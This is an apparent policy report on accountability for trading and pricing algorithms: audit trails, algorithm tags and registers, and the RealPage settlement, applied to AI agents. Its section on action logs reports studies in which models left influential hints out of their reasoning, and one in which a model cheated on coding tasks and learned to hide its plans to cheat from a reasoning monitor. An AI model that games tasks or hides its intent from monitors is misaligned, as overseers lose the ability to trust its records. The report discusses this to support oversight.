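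Opponents also went to court. One lawsuit disputes the SEC's authority to require the database. In another, an appeals court in 2025 struck down the arrangement for funding it. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT from the exchanges and pay for it with money from Congress. Firms would continue to report much the same data. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

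### Clocks and records in the EU

The EU has stricter clock rules but no central database of orders. The rules that accompanied MiFID II require high-frequency firms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds (a tenth of a millisecond) of official time, so investigators can establish which of two such firms acted first if their timestamps are more than 0.2 milliseconds apart. The tolerance is one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for trading by voice. The SEC's November proposal would allow 50 milliseconds for most clocks, 500 times the European limit for high-frequency firms. It would allow one second for clocks used only for manual orders and for reports that allocate trades to accounts.

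High-frequency trading firms in the EU must record every order, cancellation and quote in time sequence, in a format set by RTS 6, and keep the records for five years. Exchanges must keep order data for the same period. Firms report completed trades to a national supervisor by the end of the next working day, with a code for any algorithm responsible, but order records stay with firms and exchanges until a supervisor requests them.

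This arrangement is cheaper than the CAT, and it gives hackers no single store of orders to attack. It works well when an accident has one source, as in Citigroup's case, where British regulators could reconstruct events almost second by second. If an accident arose from the way many firms in several countries interacted, supervisors would first have to collect and combine the data, much as American officials did in 2010.

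### Google's search results as evidence

Competition authorities can also build a case on records of what an algorithm did. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. The Commission had analysed 5.2 terabytes of actual search results from 1.7 billion queries, and found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page.

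The Commission also had to show that a result's position affected how many clicks it received. Using experiments, surveys and click records, it found that the ten results on the first page received about 95 per cent of all clicks, while the first result on the second page received about 1 per cent. Moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half, so relevance alone did not explain why people clicked it.

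Google's internal documents helped explain the pattern. Some of its algorithms could push rival comparison services down the rankings but did not apply to Google's own. The Commission had to prove that Google treated its rivals differently and that they lost visitors because of it. The results were better evidence of this than the code, so the Commission did not have to work out the whole ranking formula, which the experts in the Trivago case tried to do.

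The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024, almost 14 years after the investigation began. By then, some of the rivals had lost most of their traffic from Google. Records helped the Commission punish the conduct but did not protect those companies while it continued.

The same is true in financial markets. In 2010 a five-second trading pause helped stop the fall in futures prices, but explaining the fall took months. The CAT would also have been too slow to use for intervention, since its records are not fully linked until days after the trade. Detailed records may also deter manipulators, though that is hard to prove. The case for collecting them is strongest where the harm is large enough to justify an investigation and a court will need to know who was responsible.

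### Action logs and written reasoning

An AI agent's action log lists the tools the agent used, what it sent to each one and what came back. If the plumber-booking agent pays a deposit to the wrong company, an investigator can use the log to check whether the agent misread an e-mail, received false bank details or ignored a correct instruction. The log should also record the model version and the full prompt, because either may have changed by the time anyone investigates.

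Many agents also write out reasoning before they act. This text may leave out what influenced the model, even though it looks like an algorithm's own account of its decision, which trading records never contained. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

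Written reasoning can still be useful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks. A monitoring program that read the model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60 per cent. But when the researchers penalised the model for writing down plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing them down. A record that shows no such plans is therefore weak evidence that the model behaved well, unless the auditor knows how the developer trained it.

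### Whether logs could hold agents to account

Anyone who wants to investigate AI agents as regulators investigate trading has to rely on four assumptions.

1. The log is complete. An exchange receives every order in a fixed format, but an agent with wide access to a computer can start a program that does things the log never mentions. Companies can reduce this problem by recording actions in the software that controls the agent's tools and network connection, where the agent cannot edit the record. Coverage is a problem even for leading developers: METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

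2. The stated reasoning led to the action. The experiment with hints counts against this, so an auditor should treat the reasoning as a lead to follow up, much like a trader's own explanation. If the log contains everything the model received, the auditor can run the same step again with one sentence of the reasoning changed, as Fish and colleagues did with their sellers' notes. If the action changes in most repetitions, that sentence probably mattered.

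3. Someone can connect the logs of different companies. Suppose a company's purchasing agent orders the wrong software licence from a supplier's sales agent. The buyer has the prompt, the model's developer may be the only one with the full reasoning, the supplier has its own agent's log, and a bank has the payment. A shared task number, passed along like the order numbers in the CAT, would connect them. But the SEC had authority over every exchange and broker that had to report, and the system still took 12 years. No regulator has similar authority over all four of these companies. It would be easier to follow the EU's approach to orders, in which each company keeps its own log in a common format and hands it over on request.

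4. Companies can keep the logs for long enough. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems, compared with five years for European trading records. American authorities charged Sarao almost five years after the crash, so six months may be too short for a harm that is slow to emerge. But longer storage creates a greater risk to privacy. The SEC could remove names from the CAT and still have a usable record of orders, whereas an agent's log may contain medical letters or whole contracts that identify people even without their names. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the list of actions for years and delete the full text sooner, unless someone reports an incident.

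## Registers and identity tags for algorithms

Order records can show which algorithm sent an order only if that algorithm has an identifier. Regulators have tried several ways of naming and listing algorithms, all called registers. If a program posts and cancels thousands of orders for one stock in a morning, the kind of register determines what the exchange's investigators can learn.

| What the register covers | What investigators can learn | Main examples |
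|---|---|---|
| Firms that use algorithms | Which firms they might question | EU notifications, China's reports on programme trading |
| Algorithms | Which programs a firm has declared, and sometimes how they work | India's retail algorithms |
| Each order, through a tag | Which program sent these orders | Germany, the EU, India |
| People who build algorithms | Who designed or supervised the program | The United States |

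### Lists of firms

Under MiFID II, a firm that trades by algorithm must notify its home supervisor and the supervisor of every exchange where it trades this way as a member. Supervisors then know which firms to question about their strategies and controls.

ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) shows how hard it is to keep even this simple list. Supervisors in 18 countries had received 246 notifications from firms based there. ESMA reported 911 from firms trading on those countries' exchanges, but the national figures it lists add up to 872. It warned that the notifications might not reflect the true number of firms. Very few exchange members without an investment firm's licence had notified anyone, though the duty covers them too. Some firms from outside the EU had sent notifications that the directive didn't require.

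The list also leaves out firms that trade through someone else's exchange membership, an arrangement called direct electronic access. The member providing the access has to notify supervisors, but it did not have to say how many clients used that access. ESMA proposed adding the clients' names, with an annual update.

MiFID II's licensing requirement for high-frequency firms had made little difference by 2021. National supervisors said no firm had needed a licence solely because it traded at high frequency. Such firms usually have direct access to an exchange, and that access already required a licence at the time.

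BaFin's *Algorithmic trading and high-frequency trading* (2020) explains that a firm may have to send the same information to BaFin and up to eight state authorities, because German states supervise their own stock exchanges. ESMA proposed a common form in 2021, and most of the firms and exchanges that responded supported it.

The United States has no equivalent list for futures trading. When the CFTC withdrew its proposed Regulation Automated Trading, it rejected a requirement to register firms that neither held customers' money nor acted as intermediaries. Having no customers is a good reason to exempt these firms from customer-protection rules, but a fault in their programs can still disrupt a market.

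China requires much more information. Since October 2023 its stock exchanges have required investors who trade by program to file a report before they start trading, and national rules followed a year later. The report covers the account, the source of the money, the type of strategy, the maximum order rate, and the software's name and developer. Investors who send at least 300 orders and cancellations a second, or 20,000 a day, count as high-frequency traders and must also report where their servers are and how they tested the system.

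In February 2024 the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges barred Lingjun, a Chinese fund manager, from trading for three days after its programs sold about 2.6 billion yuan of shares in 42 seconds. The exchanges could identify Lingjun from its accounts, so the case is weak evidence that the programme trading reports helped.

### Tags on orders in Germany

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 went further than a list by requiring members of German exchanges to mark every order that an algorithm generates. The requirement has applied since April 2014. At Eurex, the German derivatives exchange, the tag is part of the order message (FIA, 2019).

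For *What is an algorithm?* (2016), Coombs interviewed 20 people involved in the rule, including regulators, exchange staff and trading firms' compliance officers. Surveillance staff had wanted the tags because a single trader could run several programs at once under one identifier. For example, an account's orders may look like spoofing only because one program is quoting prices while another is selling shares for a client.

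German regulators preferred tags to source code, partly because firms change their algorithms every few weeks on average and nobody could keep up with reading the code. But the regulators still had to decide what to tag. Some firms thought every "if... then" instruction was an algorithm, and others thought a whole strategy was one.

The regulators chose to tag the decision path, the entire sequence of automated steps that leads to an order. If one piece of software chooses the size of an order and another chooses the exchange, the firm gives the combination a single tag. It needs a new tag if it reverses the two steps or materially changes any of seven parameters, such as price, size and venue. If each parameter had three materially different settings and a firm used every combination, it would need 2,187 (3⁷) tags. One surveillance officer told Coombs that what a firm regards as a single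 algorithm could require 5,000 tags.

A few months after tagging began, Karsten Hiestermann of Hesse's exchange supervisory authority admitted that officials had underestimated the problems and that "the quality of surveillance suffered". According to Markets Media's *German Regulator Warns on Algo Tagging*, firms had flagged between 90 and 95 per cent of orders, and the surveillance unit had bought new technology to analyse the data. Hiestermann said that the tags enabled staff to ask questions, but they still had to use their own judgement.

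Surveillance staff later told Coombs that the tags were useful, though inconsistent. Coombs notes that people who had worked hard on the rule were unlikely to call it a failure. He also could not interview the officers who used the tags every day, and he had no figures on the resulting cases. So nobody has shown that the tags caught a manipulator whom the exchange would otherwise have missed.

The evidence of an effect is better inside the firms. Before the rule, traders often refused to explain their algorithms to compliance officers. Afterwards, the officers had a legal reason to insist. At one firm, they sat in the trading room, watched traders modify code and made them justify treating any change as immaterial. This matters because regulators had been shocked by how many firms could not explain their own software. They estimated that only the largest high-frequency firms, about a fifth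 of the market, could supply documents describing how their algorithms worked.

### The European and Indian tags

MiFID II extended tagging across the EU in 2018. Each order has two codes, one for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and one for the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out. If one program decides to buy 100,000 shares and another splits the purchase into small orders, an investigator can see which program was responsible for each step. According to BaFin, the German duty to flag orders remained in force.

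The codes are specific to each firm. Under ESMA (2020) guidance, if Firm A uses an algorithm supplied by Firm B, Firm A reports the person or algorithm within Firm A that was responsible for choosing B's algorithm, not a code for B's algorithm. An investigator can therefore find out who was responsible for an order. But if ten firms use the same faulty program, their records contain ten unrelated codes, and the investigator can't tell from the codes that the program is the same.

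The FCA has kept the tags in its recent attempts to make reporting cheaper. Its *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026) cuts the number of fields in a British transaction report from 65 to 52. The FCA's *Markets in Financial Instruments* (2026), the legal text behind the reform, still requires exchanges to record the algorithms responsible for an order when the new rules begin in April 2028. For some exchange members, the record will identify an algorithm but no longer a person. During the consultation, the FCA said personal details were a frequent source of errors, according to JD Supra's *Improving UK Transaction Reporting*.

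ESMA proposed its own simplification in July 2026, under which supervisors would stop pursuing errors in certain fields. Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings* lists the short-selling indicator and several option details as examples, but not the algorithm codes.

The FCA uses transaction reports every day to look for market abuse. The decision to keep the algorithm codes suggests that supervisors value them, but it does not show what the codes have achieved, because the FCA does not say how often they matter.

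India combines tags with a list of algorithms. Since April 2026, all orders from retail investors' algorithms have had to carry an identifier issued by the exchange. Brokers register the algorithms they offer, and the exchange can use an identifier to stop one algorithm without stopping the broker. Suppliers whose customers cannot see an algorithm's logic must also register as research analysts, keep a research report on each such algorithm, and register it again when they change its logic.

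In India, investors who write their own trading programs have to register only those that send more than ten orders a second. Slower programs share a generic tag, which spares hobbyists the paperwork but doesn't distinguish one program from another. The scheme has been fully in force for only eight months, which is too short a time to judge it by enforcement.

### One strategy or a thousand

Tags and lists are useful for comparing firms only if the firms count algorithms in the same way. Coombs found that one trading firm had issued four tags since it began to comply with the German rule, while another issued thousands a year. Smaller firms barely complied. Even large firms with similar resources disagreed about which changes were material. One used a formula that gave each parameter a weight, and another gave its programmers examples and relied on their judgement.

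In its 2026 briefing, ESMA tried to settle what firms should count. It defines an algorithm as a computerised set of instructions that "autonomously determines one or more parameters of a trading order". It defines an algorithmic trading strategy as decision logic, carried out by one or more algorithms, that pursues a defined trading objective. A supervisor must be able to observe and test the strategy's behaviour and distinguish it from that of other strategies.

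ESMA wanted to prevent firms from either lumping many instruments and exchanges together as one strategy or claiming to have thousands of strategies. Suppose two firms run identical software that offers to buy and sell 50 different stocks on four exchanges, with five levels of caution. Firm A reports one strategy, while Firm B counts every combination and reports 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000.

Each combination sends 1,000 orders a day and cancels 900 of them. One day a fault makes one combination cancel all 1,000. In Firm B's records, the cancellation rate for one tag jumps from 90 to 100 per cent. In Firm A's records, total cancellations rise from 900,000 to 900,100 out of a million orders, or from 90 to 90.01 per cent, a change no supervisor would notice.

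Using more tags can make manipulation harder to detect. Suppose two firms run the same software, which posts false orders on one exchange to move the price and then trades on another. Firm A records the whole scheme under one tag. Firm B divides it between two, and the activity under each may look harmless. If Firm B also issues new tags after every small change to the software, the supervisor can't trace the history of either part.

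ESMA's definition only partly closes this gap. The five levels of caution are settings rather than objectives, so Firm B can no longer count them separately. But ESMA also says that an objective may be specific to an instrument or an exchange, so Firm A could still defensibly report one strategy and Firm B 200. The EU's rules on transaction reports seem to support Firm A's count, because they require one code for each algorithm, whatever instruments or markets it covers.

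A supervisor could avoid the choice by asking for tags with separate parts for the strategy, the software version and the settings, for example, and then grouping or separating the orders as the investigation required. Firms already hold much of this information. In its 2025 review, the FCA stressed the importance of a comprehensive inventory of algorithms, and Charles Russell Speechlys, a law firm, reports that the best firms' inventories went beyond a simple list.

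### Registering the people who build algorithms

In the United States, FINRA registers people rather than algorithms. Since January 2017, employees of its member firms have had to pass the securities trader's exam and register if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, or if they supervise that work from day to day. A junior programmer who writes part of the code under instruction does not have to do either.

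FINRA wanted at least one registered person to understand both the strategy and the software. Under its rule, if a firm buys an algorithm and does not significantly change it, the person who monitors its performance has to register, so someone in the firm is always answerable for it.

The exam mainly tests knowledge of trading rules, so passing it is weak evidence that someone can write safe software. A registered designer at Knight Capital might have insisted that someone check the technician's work, but registration alone would not have provided that check.

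### Pricing algorithms and the substitutes for a register

No competition authority appears to run a general register of pricing algorithms. The closest equivalent is in American insurance, where most states require car and home insurers to file their rates and the rules for calculating them. In some states, the regulator must approve these before insurers can use them. In 2013, Allstate filed a new pricing method in Maryland, and the state's regulator rejected it as discriminatory. Seven years later, journalists at The Markup and Consumer Reports used the filing to show that the method would have imposed its largest increases on customers who already paid a lot.

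The filings worked because the regulator had a standard to apply and the power to refuse, and because insurers change their rates infrequently. A retailer that changes thousands of prices a day could not wait for approval of each change, but it could file its pricing method instead.

Since November 2025, New York has required most businesses that set prices by algorithm using a customer's personal data to show the customer the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A customer who is offered a hotel room for $200 learns that personal data played a part, but not which data, or whether another customer would pay $180. An auditor could use the notice to decide which companies to test, but would still need to run the tests.

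Companies may also ignore such laws. An earlier New York City law requires employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring software. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers can decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it.

China has a register of algorithms, though it wasn't designed for competition cases. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the internet regulator. The category includes systems that rank products and assign deliveries. Companies submit a self-assessment, and the regulator publishes a short description of each algorithm. The first list, published in August 2022, had 30 entries.

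The descriptions are too general for an outsider to test. A platform might say that it ranks products by relevance and past purchases, which would be true whether or not it also favoured its own goods. Officials receive more detail in the self-assessments, but these are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how accurate they are or how often officials use them.

Governments have struggled to list even their own algorithms. The Netherlands opened a public register in December 2022. Two years later, the country's Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI and counted 433 systems, only 5 per cent of which were in the register. Registration was not yet compulsory, but making it compulsory may not be enough. Britain made its register mandatory for central government departments in early 2024. In November of that year, The Guardian reported that no department had added a record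 under the new rule.

The Dutch figure is unusually informative because the auditors made their own count. Without an independent count, readers can't tell from a register's entries whether it is complete.

### What to identify when software acts as an agent

Most existing proposals for AI agents resemble one of these schemes. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems. Developers must register a system before they sell it, and public bodies must register their use of it. Private companies that only use a system do not have to register. A general-purpose agent belongs in the database only if it has a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants. The EU has moved to postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how complete the database will be.

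In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer and colleagues documented 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them. A list like this can show what developers don't disclose, but researchers choose which agents to include, and the list can't connect an agent to a particular action.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, such as one running copy of an agent. Anyone dealing with the agent could use the identifier to look up the underlying system and its record of past incidents.

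Anyone designing such a scheme will face a worse version of ESMA's counting problem. Suppose a company offers the plumber-booking agent to 10,000 households that each use it twice a week. The company revises the prompt at the start of every week, and twice a year it changes the underlying model at the same time.

| Unit | Entries in a year | What an investigator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 | Find other products with the same flaw |
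| Deployment (a model with its prompt and tools) | 52 | Connect a failure to one version of the product |
| Instance (one household's agent) | 10,000 | Stop one agent without stopping the rest |
| Task (one booking) | 1,040,000 | Trace one payment |

No single unit serves all four purposes. A sensible scheme would list models and deployments in a register and tag each task with the codes for its model, deployment and instance. The company's software could create the tags automatically, so even a million would cost little, and the register would stay short.

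Such a scheme would be worth its cost only under four conditions.

1. Companies count in the same way. Models are fairly easy to count, but deployments are not, because a company could treat every customer's settings as a new deployment or describe all its agents as one. Tags with several parts reduce the harm, since an investigator can regroup the tasks. The regulator would still have to define when a new prompt creates a new version, and the simplest rule is that every change does.

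2. Agents cannot easily drop their tags or copy someone else's. Copying is the smaller problem. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, are working on a way for agents to sign their requests to websites cryptographically, so that an impostor could not use a registered agent's name. But anyone can download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, and run it without a tag. A company that builds a product on such a model can still register its deployment. A fraudster will not. An exchange can reject untagged orders because it knows all its members and every algorithm must have a tag, whereas a website that rejected untagged visitors would turn away ordinary people. Websites and banks could instead demand a tag for particular privileges, such as making many requests a second or paying from a company's account. India's threshold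 of ten orders a second follows similar reasoning.

3. The tag leads to someone who can answer for the agent. The European codes do this well, because they identify the firm that chose the software, but they hide the connection between firms that use the same program. For agents, that connection matters as much as the user's name, since a flaw in one model can affect thousands of products. The tag therefore has to identify both the company that deployed the agent and the model. If the company has altered an open-weight model, it should give the altered version its own code and name the original, because a flaw may have survived the changes.

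4. Someone uses the information. German exchanges had surveillance departments that had asked for tags and already watched every order. Nobody watches what agents do across the whole economy, and a register that officials consult only after a scandal will probably be out of date by then. The most promising places to start are payment networks and large online marketplaces, which already look for fraud and can block an account. They could also check the register against their own traffic, as the Dutch auditors checked theirs against a separate count, and report agents that ought to be in it and are not.

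## When competitors share one supplier's software

A register can show that several rivals use the same program, but not whether the program leads them to charge similar prices. Competition authorities now face that question in housing and hotels, where one supplier may serve many competing firms.

### How one program can align rivals' prices

Suppose two landlords own similar blocks of flats on the same street and advertise flats at $1,500 a month. Landlord A has ten empty flats and suspects that landlord B is quietly giving new tenants a free month, which would reduce B's average rent over a year to $1,375 a month. A therefore plans to cut its rent to $1,400.

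Both landlords then buy the same pricing software, and each agrees to send the supplier its leases, applications and vacancies every night. The software now uses B's private data when it advises A. That data shows that B's tenants pay the full $1,500 and that B has only two flats left, so the software advises A not to cut its rent.

The software also calculates both landlords' rents the same way. If it recommends $1,560 to each, and each knows the other uses it, neither has much reason to fear that the other will stay at $1,500.

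Either landlord could still reject the software's recommendations. But if staff have to justify every rejection, while the software applies accepted prices automatically, many recommendations will become actual rents without the landlords ever having to speak to each other.

### What hub-and-spoke collusion requires

Lawyers call this arrangement hub-and-spoke collusion. The supplier is the hub, and its dealings with each competing customer are the spokes. Selling the same product to rivals is normal business, so a claimant generally also has to prove an understanding among the rivals, called the rim.

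Firms do not break US law on anticompetitive agreements merely by using the same data or algorithm, according to Goodwin's *Algorithmic Pricing and AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* (2026). Courts have looked for something more, such as software that uses rivals' current private data to set each firm's price, or features that steer users towards similar prices. In August 2025 an appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The customers who sued did not allege that the software shared one hotel's confidential data with another.

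The EU test relies more on what each firm knew. In the Eturas case, a Lithuanian travel booking system sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts. Goodwin explains that an authority can infer participation if firms knew of the common system, tacitly accepted it and did not publicly distance themselves from it. The firms then have to rebut the inference, for example by showing that they systematically exceeded the cap.

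Mohan (2026), a lawyer at Shoosmiths, infers from two proposed American settlements that firms may be liable if a supplier offers them a coordinated pricing model, each knows that its rivals have received the same offer, and they all adopt it. Keeping the right to override the software may not protect them. But these are the government's theories, and the companies settled before they were tested at trial.

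### The allegations against RealPage

One of those settlements was with RealPage, the largest American supplier of commercial software for setting apartment rents. The US Department of Justice and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six large property managers as defendants in January 2025.

According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of RealPage's products used landlords' private records to recommend rents to their competitors. The records included applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The government also alleged that landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage organised for its customers.

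Some of the software's features allegedly pushed rents upwards. For each type of flat, the software used competitors' data to calculate a price range. Its recommendations could rise above the range but not fall below it. Suppose the range is $1,400 to $1,700, and the model initially calculates a rent of $1,350 half the time and $1,750 the other half. The average recommendation would be $1,550 without the range, but it is $1,575 with it, because the software raises the $1,350 rents to $1,400 and leaves the $1,750 rents unchanged.

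The government separately claimed that RealPage had monopolised the market for such software, because suppliers without a similar store of private data could not compete.

RealPage denied breaking the law. It argued that landlords were free to reject its recommendations and often did, that the software recommended decreases as well as increases, and that a housing shortage caused high rents. When the company settled, its lawyer said the agreement was "necessary to provide certainty", according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

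The freedom to reject a recommendation is a limited defence because a rejected recommendation can still influence the price. A landlord who would have charged $1,500 may receive a recommendation of $1,560, reject it and settle on $1,530. The records would show a rejection, even though the software had raised the rent by $30.

### Limits on data, and a monitor

RealPage and the government announced their settlement in November 2025. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) treats the software's operation separately from its training.

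When the software recommends a rent, it generally may not use private data from properties with other owners. There are narrow exceptions, such as for a new building with no history of its own. The software can then use records from another owner's building, but only one in a different metropolitan area.

RealPage may still train its models on landlords' private data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. If a tenant signs an 18-month lease on 1 January 2025, the record will be 13 months old on 1 February 2026, but RealPage can't use it because the lease is still running. But the settlement treats every lease in a copy of the database as inactive once the copy is at least 16 months old. RealPage could therefore start using a copy made on the day the tenant signed when it reaches that age on 1 May 2026, two months before the lease ends. The Justice Department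 considered this safe because only about 7 per cent of American leases last longer than a year.

The rules also limit what the models can learn. RealPage may use other landlords' private rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will accept a renewal offer. Its existing models must not identify geographic effects below the state level, and new models trained on private data must not identify any below the national level. This makes it harder for a model to learn rent patterns in one neighbourhood.

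The settlement also changes the software's features. Landlords must set their own limits for accepting recommendations automatically, and RealPage may not reward them for accepting. Recommendations must be able to fall as far below the price range as they can rise above it. In the example, a landlord who allowed 5 per cent in each direction could receive both the $1,350 and the $1,750 recommendation.

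The government chooses a monitor, paid by RealPage, to check compliance for three years, and can extend that term by up to 18 months. The monitor can interview employees, inspect code and obtain documents showing how RealPage trains its models. Its annual reports go to the government and are normally confidential, so outside researchers may never learn what the inspections found.

### The court's approval and the remaining cases

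The government received eight public comments on the settlement and stood by it, according to the Justice Department's *Response to Public Comments* (2026). *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's own claims against the company were continuing.

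RealPage has since argued that the federal settlement leaves the states with nothing to sue over, which the states dispute (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In the District of Columbia's separate case, a judge cancelled the trial planned for March 2027 (Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in that litigation (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). None of these cases has reached a trial, so they have not established whether the software raised rents or by how much.

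### Checking the inputs instead of the behaviour

The federal remedy mainly restricts what goes into the algorithm and appoints a monitor to check compliance. The Justice Department said that settling avoided the time, expense and uncertainty of a trial. At trial, the government would probably have had to argue about what landlords would have charged without the software. The monitor instead has to establish which records the software reads, how old the training data are and whether landlords choose their own settings.

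Source code is more useful for checking which data the software uses than for detecting tacit collusion. A monitor can trace a table of leases into the software without having to explain why the model recommends $1,560. The limits on data also continue to apply when RealPage retrains its models, whereas a test of the current version might reveal little about the next one.

The main objection is that rivals can keep prices high without sharing private data. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger competition enforcement, points out that RealPage could recommend a 20 per cent rent increase to every landlord in a city. Each landlord could then raise rents by 10 per cent, expecting its rivals to receive similar advice.

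That example does not explain why a landlord with empty flats would not undercut the others. One reason could be that software quickly matches any cut in publicly advertised rents. Margins rose at competing German petrol stations even though they could respond only to public prices, so removing private data may not be enough. But flats vary more than petrol does, and advertised rents may hide discounts.

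The American Antitrust Institute also found possible gaps in the wording. A landlord can still gather private information about competitors and enter it in the software for its own use. The judgment expressly forbids RealPage from using this information for training, although the group says it may, and RealPage may not pass it to other landlords either. The remaining gap matters most in a city where a few landlords already exchange information, though that exchange may itself be illegal.

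The line between public and private data can also favor firms. Under a later proposed settlement with the property manager Willow Bridge, information is not private merely because it requires a paid subscription (Justice Department (2026)). A landlord could therefore lawfully buy detailed market data that few renters would ever see.

For five years, the government can partly answer these objections by asking the court for further measures if it decides that the settlement has not fully remedied the harm. The settlement does not require anyone to measure rents, but the American Antitrust Institute asked the government to track them in the affected cities, which would give it a basis for such a request. It is too early to look for an effect, because RealPage had 180 days from an interim court order to comply with most of the data limits.

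### California's law and the British hotel investigation

A California law in force since 1 January 2026 regulates how people use shared pricing algorithms. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price or other commercial term. The law forbids using or supplying such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and forbids coercing another firm into adopting the algorithm's recommendations.

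The law could cover software that only reads public websites, because the definition isn't limited to private data. But using such software is not illegal in itself. A claimant has to show a conspiracy or coercion, although the law makes it easier to get a conspiracy claim past the first stage of a lawsuit. The law probably wouldn't cover two landlords whose software independently learns to match every price cut.

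Britain's CMA began investigating Hilton, IHG and Marriott on 24 February 2026. It suspects the hotel chains of sharing competitively sensitive information through a data analytics tool. The concern is that a hotel with access to its rivals' private figures can predict their prices and has less reason to compete. Goodwin notes that the CMA also acknowledged the benefits of such tools, including lower costs and faster responses to demand.

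The investigation shows that an authority can look into the exchange of information without first proving that an algorithm set the prices. It was a week old when Mohan described it in March, and opening a case is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

### Responsibility for bought-in trading algorithms

Financial regulators place responsibility first on the firm using the software. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA says that a trading firm using someone else's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6. The firm must understand and control the algorithm and be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. Its contract with the supplier must give it access to data, test documents and records.

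If one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, both firms are responsible for compliance. If the supplier is outside the EU and has no licence there, the European trading firm is solely responsible, so a supervisor always has a local firm to question.

This works well for a fault that one firm can find, such as an algorithm that keeps sending the same order, but less well for a problem spread across customers. Landlord A could test its software thoroughly and still not discover that the supplier had used A's leases to advise Landlord B. A small firm may also lack the bargaining power to get the access it needs.

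The proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 homes, makes the user of pricing software responsible and also provides a check on the supplier. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Willow Bridge must give the government 30 days' notice before switching to another company's pricing software. It must also obtain a certificate that the software meets the limits on competitors' data, or accept a monitor.

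| Approach | Who has the main duty | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage settlement | Supplier | Data, code and software features |
| Proposed Willow Bridge settlement | User | The supplier's certificate, and the user's own software |
| California's law | Both | Evidence of conspiracy or coercion |
| ESMA's briefing | User | Contracts, tests, records and the power to suspend |

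### Many agents built on a few models

Companies that run AI agents also share suppliers, because a few developers provide most of the leading models. Suppose 500 hotels use agents to set room prices. The agents run on three models, and 200 of the hotels bought their agents from one hotel software company.

The specialist company is the supplier most like RealPage, because it knows that its customers compete, writes the agents' instructions and may hold every customer's booking data. The model developers may not know that the hotels are using their models to set prices. Hotels that only shared a general-purpose model would probably not be engaging in hub-and-spoke collusion under US law, which requires more than a shared algorithm.

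A regulator could apply a version of the RealPage remedy to these agents, but four assumptions behind it need testing.

1. Auditing the supplier covers what matters. One inspection of the specialist company would cover the instructions and data behind 200 hotels' agents, and an inspection of three developers would cover the models behind all 500. But a hotel can add its own instructions, which may change the prices its agent sets. The regulator therefore needs access to both suppliers and users. It should start with companies that sell the same specialised agent to competitors, since they have the most influence over prices and the fewest products to inspect.

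2. Users can get enough information to be responsible for a bought-in agent. A hotel can keep its prompts, record what its agent does and switch the agent off. It can't inspect the training data or negotiate special terms with a large developer. A standard certificate, like the one Willow Bridge needs, could help, provided that someone independent checks whether it is true. The certificate should cover how the supplier handles customers' data, because users cannot discover that by testing their own agents.

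3. The auditor can separate forbidden inputs from permitted ones. This is feasible while an agent is running. The auditor can check whether one hotel's occupancy figures enter the prompt, memory or search results of another hotel's agent. Developers generally promise business customers not to train on their data by default, and an auditor could check that promise too. It is much harder to sort the enormous collection of text behind a general-purpose model into public and private data. A document may have leaked onto a website years ago, and the developer may not know who owned it.

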